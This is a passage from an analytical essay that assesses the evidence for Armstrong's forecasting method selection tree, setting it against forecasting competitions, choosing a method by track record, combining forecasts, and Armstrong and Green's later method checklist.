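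Armstrong concluded that unbiased experts are better than participants at predicting other people's behaviour. He criticised Lewis-Beck and Tien for asking 1,000 to 2,000 voters to predict the winner of an election when ten political experts would probably have been enough.

Later work by Andreas Graefe, one of Armstrong's co-authors, suggests that Armstrong was wrong about this. In *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections* (2014), Graefe looked at 217 surveys that had asked Americans who would win the presidential election. The majority of respondents were right in 193 of them, or 89%. In the last 100 days before the elections from 1988 to 2012, these surveys were more accurate than expert judgment, polls of voting intentions, prediction markets and quantitative models.

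The two sets of results can be reconciled because individual biases can partly cancel out in a representative sample, so a group of voters can forecast well even if the average voter does not. Lemert's individual voters were less accurate than his experts, but a majority of voters was right on both referendums.

Neither study really tests the choice in the tree, which is between experts predicting what customers will do and customers saying what they would do themselves. The evidence on the methods at the end of this branch is also uneven:

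- **Judgmental bootstrapping** beat unaided judgment in eight of 11 comparisons, tied in two and lost one. The typical reduction in error was only about 6%. The loss came when experts relied on a variable that did not predict the outcome, since an equation repeats such a mistake every time.
- **Conjoint analysis** has few direct comparisons with other methods, despite its popularity. In an experiment with 518 people buying chocolate bars, it overestimated what they would pay by 70% to 180%, compared with a lottery designed to reveal their true limit.
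- **Intentions** have a strong relationship with behaviour, according to a review by Kim and Hunter of 47 comparisons with over 10,000 people. This does not show that they forecast better than experts do.

Expert systems, another of the tree's methods for comparing policies, beat unaided judgment in six of eight comparisons. They lost to bootstrapping in two comparisons and tied with it in two, so bootstrapping, which is cheaper, seems like the better place to start.

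### Simple methods and machine learning

Armstrong's preference for simple methods applies to the whole tree. In *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, Armstrong (1984) concluded that sophisticated techniques had barely improved accuracy, and he recommended simple methods and combinations of forecasts. Other researchers reached similar conclusions about forecasts of population and tourism.

The evidence for combining forecasts is fairly strong. Green and colleagues cite Armstrong's review of 30 studies, in which combined forecasts had errors 12% smaller than the average error of their component forecasts. This doesn't show that combining beats the best component forecast, but a forecaster usually doesn't know beforehand which one will be best.

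The evidence for Armstrong's advice against neural nets was weaker, even in 2012. Adya and Collopy had found 11 studies good enough to compare neural nets with other methods, and neural nets did better in eight. Green and Armstrong suspected that journals preferred to publish favourable results, so they gave more weight to the M3 competition. Across its 3,003 series, neural nets were 3.4% less accurate than exponential smoothing with a damped trend, which assumes that growth gradually levels off. That difference is a reason to prefer the simpler method, but it is weak evidence that neural nets would never improve.

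The next competition, M4, had 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the six entries using only machine learning all did worse than a simple average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. This is consistent with Armstrong's preference for simple methods. But the winning entry, which was almost 10% more accurate than this average, combined exponential smoothing with a neural net.

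The M5 competition, in 2020, produced stronger evidence against Armstrong. Competitors forecast sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten shops, using data on prices and holidays as well as past sales. *M5 Accuracy Competition* (2022), by the same three researchers, reports that most of the best entries used machine learning based on decision trees, and that the third-place entry averaged 43 neural nets. Each of the top five was more than 20% more accurate than the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing. However, only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat that benchmark, so complexity did not help most of the teams that tried it.

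Since then, researchers have built foundation models for time series, which are large neural nets that learn from a huge collection of series and can forecast a new one without further training. *fev-bench* (Shchur and colleagues, 2025) compared several with older methods on 100 forecasting tasks, and the best foundation models beat all the statistical baselines, including automatic versions of exponential smoothing. Amazon researchers built this benchmark and Amazon makes some of the models, so independent tests are useful, but the results point in the same direction as those of M5.

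Armstrong's blanket advice to avoid neural nets is therefore out of date. A retailer with thousands of related series should at least test them. His more basic advice to demand good evidence before accepting a complicated method has held up better, because that evidence now exists for some complicated methods. The new results mostly concern problems with plenty of data, so they change little in the judgmental half of the tree.

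## Is the tree a better way to choose than the alternatives?

No published study appears to have given forecasters the selection tree and measured what they chose or how accurate their forecasts were. Good evidence for the separate branches doesn't prove that people choose better when they use the tree, because they might misjudge their situation or might have picked the same method without it.

The case for the tree therefore depends on indirect comparisons with other ways of choosing a method. The tree looks better than picking whatever is familiar or popular, but it is less clearly better than using several methods and averaging their forecasts, which Armstrong mostly recommended by 2018.

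### The six ways Armstrong compared

In the chapter that introduced the tree, Armstrong compared six ways of choosing a forecasting method:

- Convenience: use whatever is easy, which is usually a method the forecaster already knows.
- Market popularity: use what other organisations use.
- Structured judgment: list criteria such as accuracy and cost, then have experts rate each method against them.
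- Statistical criteria: use tests such as whether a model's estimated effects are statistically significant.
- Relative track records: compare how accurately the methods have forecast in this same situation.
- Guidelines from research: use what has worked in this type of situation. The tree is one of these.

Armstrong accepts choosing a method for convenience when little is likely to change or when errors would have minor consequences, and he thinks such situations are common. In other situations, forecasters who choose this way risk applying their favourite technique to everything. For example, statisticians sometimes use Box-Jenkins procedures (a family of extrapolation models) because they trained in them, even though these procedures may mystify the managers who need the forecast.

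Armstrong considers structured judgment promising, but his evidence comes from other kinds of selection, such as job interviews. One advantage over the tree is that an organisation can set its own criteria. In a survey, 322 researchers, educators, practitioners and decision makers rated the importance of accuracy at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and ease of interpretation at 5.7. The tree has no question about whether the people who receive the forecast will understand the method.

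Statistical criteria help only after the forecaster has chosen a general type of method. For example, a company can't use a significance test to decide between role playing and conjoint analysis.

Track records are the most direct evidence, but they are expensive to collect, and an informal reputation is a poor substitute. Hamilton, an editor of the Wall Street Journal, was known as a successful forecaster of the stock market, but when Alfred Cowles checked the 90 changes Hamilton had forecast between 1902 and 1929, half were wrong. Even a properly measured record may not help if conditions that were stable in the past become unstable.

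### Why popularity is a poor guide

In a 1987 survey of 134 US companies, 44.8% regularly used the opinions of their sales force to forecast sales, and only 11.2% used exponential smoothing. A method's popularity doesn't show that it forecasts better, because few companies compare methods and a bad one can stay popular for a long time. Surveys have also tended to leave out role playing, judgmental bootstrapping, conjoint analysis and expert systems, so a forecaster who copies the most popular methods is unlikely to come across them.

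Armstrong's best example is a survey he published with Brodie and McIntyre in 1987 on how to forecast competitors' actions. They asked 59 practitioners which methods they used, and asked 15 marketing experts and 18 forecasting experts which methods they preferred:

| Method | Practitioners using it | Marketing experts preferring it | Forecasting experts preferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 85% | 100% | 83% |
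| Extrapolation from similar situations | 58% | 53% | 50% |
| Asking competitors their intentions | 22% | 60% | 33% |
| Small-scale experiments | 17% | 60% | 22% |
| Game theory | 8% | 47% | 22% |
| Role playing | 7% | 20% | 61% |

Practitioners hardly ever used role playing, although most of the forecasting experts favoured it. Green's later tests on eight conflicts suggest that the forecasting experts were right to favour it, and to be less keen on game theory than the marketing experts were.

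But all three groups put expert opinion first, and in Green's tests experts without a structured procedure did little better than guessing. The survey therefore also shows a risk in using structured judgment to choose a method. A company that asked these forecasting experts to vote would have chosen expert opinion, whereas the tree leads to role playing or analogies for a conflict with little data and large changes.

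### Earlier charts for choosing a method

In 1971, before Armstrong's tree, Chambers, Mullick and Smith published a similar fold-out chart in the *Harvard Business Review*. It compared 18 techniques on six points, including accuracy, cost and the data required. The magazine sold over 210,000 reprints in the next 17 years. According to Armstrong, the chart reflected its authors' opinions.

Georgoff and Murdick made a more ambitious chart in 1986, rating 20 methods on 16 criteria. That took 320 ratings, but they cited only ten empirical studies, so most of the ratings must have been opinion too.

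The tree needs much less evidence than a grid of ratings because it has only 13 endpoints. Armstrong also had far more research to draw on. The tree is easier to use, too, because answering its questions leads to a method, whereas someone reading a grid still has to decide how much money extra accuracy is worth. But a wrong answer to an early question, such as whether there are enough data, leads to the wrong half of the chart, while one wrong rating in a grid would often make no difference to the choice.

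Armstrong's tree is better grounded than the earlier charts, but it still relies partly on his opinion. Green and colleagues wrote in 2010 that its recommendations are "based on expert judgment grounded in research studies", which seems fair. For example, research supports using causal models when large changes are coming, but Armstrong cites no study showing that a forecaster should consider conflict before policy analysis.

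### How could someone test the tree?

Armstrong knew that this evidence was missing. In 2001 he suggested an experiment to test whether structured procedures help people choose a method. Researchers would take situations in which earlier studies had identified the best method and describe them to forecasters without revealing the answer. Some forecasters would use a structured procedure, others with similar experience would not, and the researchers would compare how well the two groups chose.

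This experiment would be worth running with the tree, but if the "best" methods came from the same studies that Armstrong used to draw it, the results would mainly show whether people can follow the tree. A stronger test would have both groups forecast new problems and then compare their forecasts with the outcomes.

The closest research is about choosing between statistical models. Many forecasting programs let users pick a model themselves, but the Lancaster Centre for Forecasting's *Can we rely on judgment to select the best forecasting model?* reports that there was little or no research on how well they do it. *Judgmental selection of forecasting models* (Petropoulos, 2018) describes an experiment with almost 700 participants, including practitioners. In one version of the task, people chose a model directly. In another, they only decided whether the series had a trend or a seasonal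 pattern, and their answers determined the model. Forecasts based on people's judgment were about as accurate as those from a standard algorithm, if not more accurate, and judgment helped people avoid the worst models.

Deciding whether there is a trend is a little like using the tree, because the forecaster answers a question about the problem instead of picking a method by name. But a trend is visible in the data, and it is much harder to judge whether a new product will change a market. These results are therefore only weak evidence about how well people would answer Armstrong's questions.

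### Choosing by track record

Armstrong found only two studies of whether track records help people choose, and both compared extrapolation methods.

Makridakis (1990) tested four methods on 111 series from the first M-competition. For each series, he found which method had the lowest error at each forecast horizon and used it to forecast a later period. When methods were about equally accurate, he combined them. This procedure was more accurate than using a single method for all horizons, and slightly more accurate on average than giving all the methods equal weight.

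Fildes (1989) used two methods to forecast the number of telephone lines in 263 localities. He compared choosing one method for all the localities with choosing separately for each. The two approaches were about equally accurate for forecasts up to six months ahead, but at 12 months the error was about 6% higher with one method for all. However, choosing separately was no more accurate than combining the two methods.

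Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, ran a much larger comparison, with 12 extrapolation methods and 998 monthly series from the M3 competition. The best single method had a typical error of 7.3%. Choosing the best method for each series with perfect hindsight would have reduced this to 5.3%. Choosing well could therefore improve accuracy considerably, if forecasters can do it without hindsight.

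They tried four practical rules. The worst was to choose the method that best fitted the past data, which counts against a common statistical criterion. The best was to have each method make forecasts for a trial period, average its errors over horizons of one to 18 months, and choose the method with the lowest average.

Fildes and Petropoulos tested the rules on every possible set of two or more methods. Choosing separately for each series with the best rule beat both a single method and a simple average in most of these sets. But the sets overlap heavily and use the same series, so winning in most of them is weaker evidence than it sounds. The gains were also modest, with the error of their recommended strategy 4.7% lower than that of exponential smoothing with a damped trend. They picked that strategy after seeing the test results, so the true gain is probably smaller.

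They then tested their recommendations on 251 products from a British maker of household and personal care goods. Choosing separately reduced errors by 5% overall, but a simple average did very well in comparison.

Choosing a method separately for each series seems most worthwhile when the series have clear trends or seasonal patterns, the methods make different mistakes, and the same methods keep doing well. If one method is best for almost every series, a company should use it for all of them. If the rankings keep changing, averaging the methods' forecasts is safer.

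None of this is a direct alternative to the tree. Fildes and Petropoulos mention Armstrong's tree as guidance for a step before the forecaster compares extrapolation methods. A retailer can use the tree to settle on extrapolation, then use a track record to choose among the 12 versions, which the tree doesn't distinguish. But a company launching its first product has no track record to consult.

Software already makes many of these choices automatically. Each of the foundation models that Shchur and colleagues compared in 2025 can forecast all of a company's series, so the company still has to choose a model but no longer needs to pick a method for each product.

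### Combining instead of choosing

The main rival to the tree is to stop looking for the best method and average several. There is a mathematical reason why this is hard to get badly wrong:

error of the average forecast ≤ average error of the forecasts

where errors are absolute, so that being 10 too high is as bad as being 10 too low. Suppose two methods forecast sales of 90 and 120, and actual sales are 100. The errors are 10 and 20, which average 15, but the average forecast is 105 and its error is only 5. The gain comes from the forecasts falling on opposite sides of the truth. If they had been 110 and 120, the error of the average would have been 15, the same as the average error.

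In Armstrong's review of 30 studies, combining forecasts reduced error by an average of 12% (range 3% to 24%) compared with the average error of the individual forecasts. The absolute error of a simple average can never be larger than the average absolute error of its components, so some of this advantage is expected from arithmetic alone. The review does not address whether combining beats the method that the tree would have selected, which is the comparison that matters for judging the tree.

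Suppose three methods have typical errors of 10%, 12% and 14%. Their average error is 12%, which a 12% reduction would lower to about 10.6%. To match that, a forecaster using the tree would have to pick the best method about four times in five, assuming the mistakes were split evenly between the other two. If the errors were 10%, 20% and 30%, being right about half the time would be enough. So the tree is most useful when some methods are much worse than others.

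Combining can also reduce error by more than 12%. Armstrong and Green note in *Forecasting Methods and Principles* (2018) that the 30 studies mostly combined forecasts from a single method, and such forecasts tend to err in the same direction. Averaging forecasts from different methods should help more. In a study of US economic growth forecasts, combining forecasts from two economists who used similar techniques reduced the mean squared error by 2%, compared with 21% for two who used dissimilar techniques.

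Armstrong and Green's most striking example is PollyVote, a project that averages polls, expert surveys and other kinds of forecasts of US presidential elections. Over the last 100 days of seven campaigns, its average error was 1.1 percentage points, compared with a median of 1.8 for the component methods. They add this reduction of roughly 40% to the 12.5% from combining forecasts within a method, and estimate a total reduction of more than half. The total should be slightly lower, about 47%, because the second reduction applies to an error that is already smaller. Presidential elections attract an unusual number of good forecasts, so most companies should expect a smaller reduction.

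People are still reluctant to combine forecasts. In one experiment, 203 Americans saw the past errors of five experts who predicted cinema attendance, and only 5% chose to use all five experts' forecasts. In January 2015, New York City officials had two forecasts for a snowstorm and acted on the one they thought was better, which turned out to be the worse of the two.

The tree already ends with combining forecasts, as Armstrong would point out to anyone who prefers that approach, but it leads to only one method and doesn't help forecasters find others to combine with it. Averaging every method would also be unwise. Fildes and Petropoulos found that poor methods made the simple average less accurate, and in a conflict, adding the forecasts of experts who barely beat chance to a role-playing forecast would probably make it worse. Forecasters need a way to decide which methods to include in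 the average, and the tree was not designed for that.

### Armstrong's later checklists

In his last years of work on method selection, Armstrong moved from choosing one method towards using as many good ones as possible. Armstrong and Green (2017), in a draft of *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, say it is a mistake to use only the most familiar method or only the one that seems best for the problem. Finding the one that seems best is more or less what the tree was for. They gave companies the same advice in *Demand Forecasting II* (2017).

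The 2018 version has a checklist of 15 methods. For each one, it lists what the forecaster and any experts or respondents need to know. The forecaster ticks every usable method and records how many variations of it to run. For important problems, Armstrong and Green recommend using at least two variations of each of three methods, then averaging the forecasts first within each method and then across methods.

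They never mention the selection tree, so they do not formally withdraw it, but the checklist takes over its job. It also conflicts with the tree in several places:

- In place of the tree's econometric method, the checklist has only simple regression, with one cause, and "knowledge models", a broader name for the index method.
- Conjoint analysis was an endpoint of the tree but is not one of the 15 methods.
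- The later tree allowed structured adjustments to a finished forecast. Armstrong and Green now say to avoid adjustments, because a combination of diverse methods should already include the relevant information.

Armstrong and Green added this restriction on regression late, and a November 2017 draft still lacked it. Some of their evidence against using several causes in one regression is weak. In one test, forecasts of the populations of 100 North Carolina counties had errors 64% larger with a six-variable regression than with an average of six one-variable regressions. But across 20 other data sets, multiple regression produced only 1% fewer correct forecasts than equal weights. This evidence is not enough to dismiss the many studies in which econometric models beat extrapolation.

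The 2018 paper includes some evidence for matching the method to the situation. One of its tables, updated from *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015), shows an average error reduction of 18% from selecting methods validated for the situation. That figure is based on only three papers, and it is not a test of the tree or the checklist.

To support checklists in general, Armstrong and Green cite a study of hospitals in eight cities, where the death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once staff used a 19-item checklist. The study is good evidence that checklists stop people from skipping steps they know are important, but much weaker evidence that a forecaster will choose better methods with this checklist than with the tree. The checklist also takes more work, since it calls for six forecasts rather than one. The extra work is easy to justify for a new factory,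 but harder for a single item in a sales catalogue.
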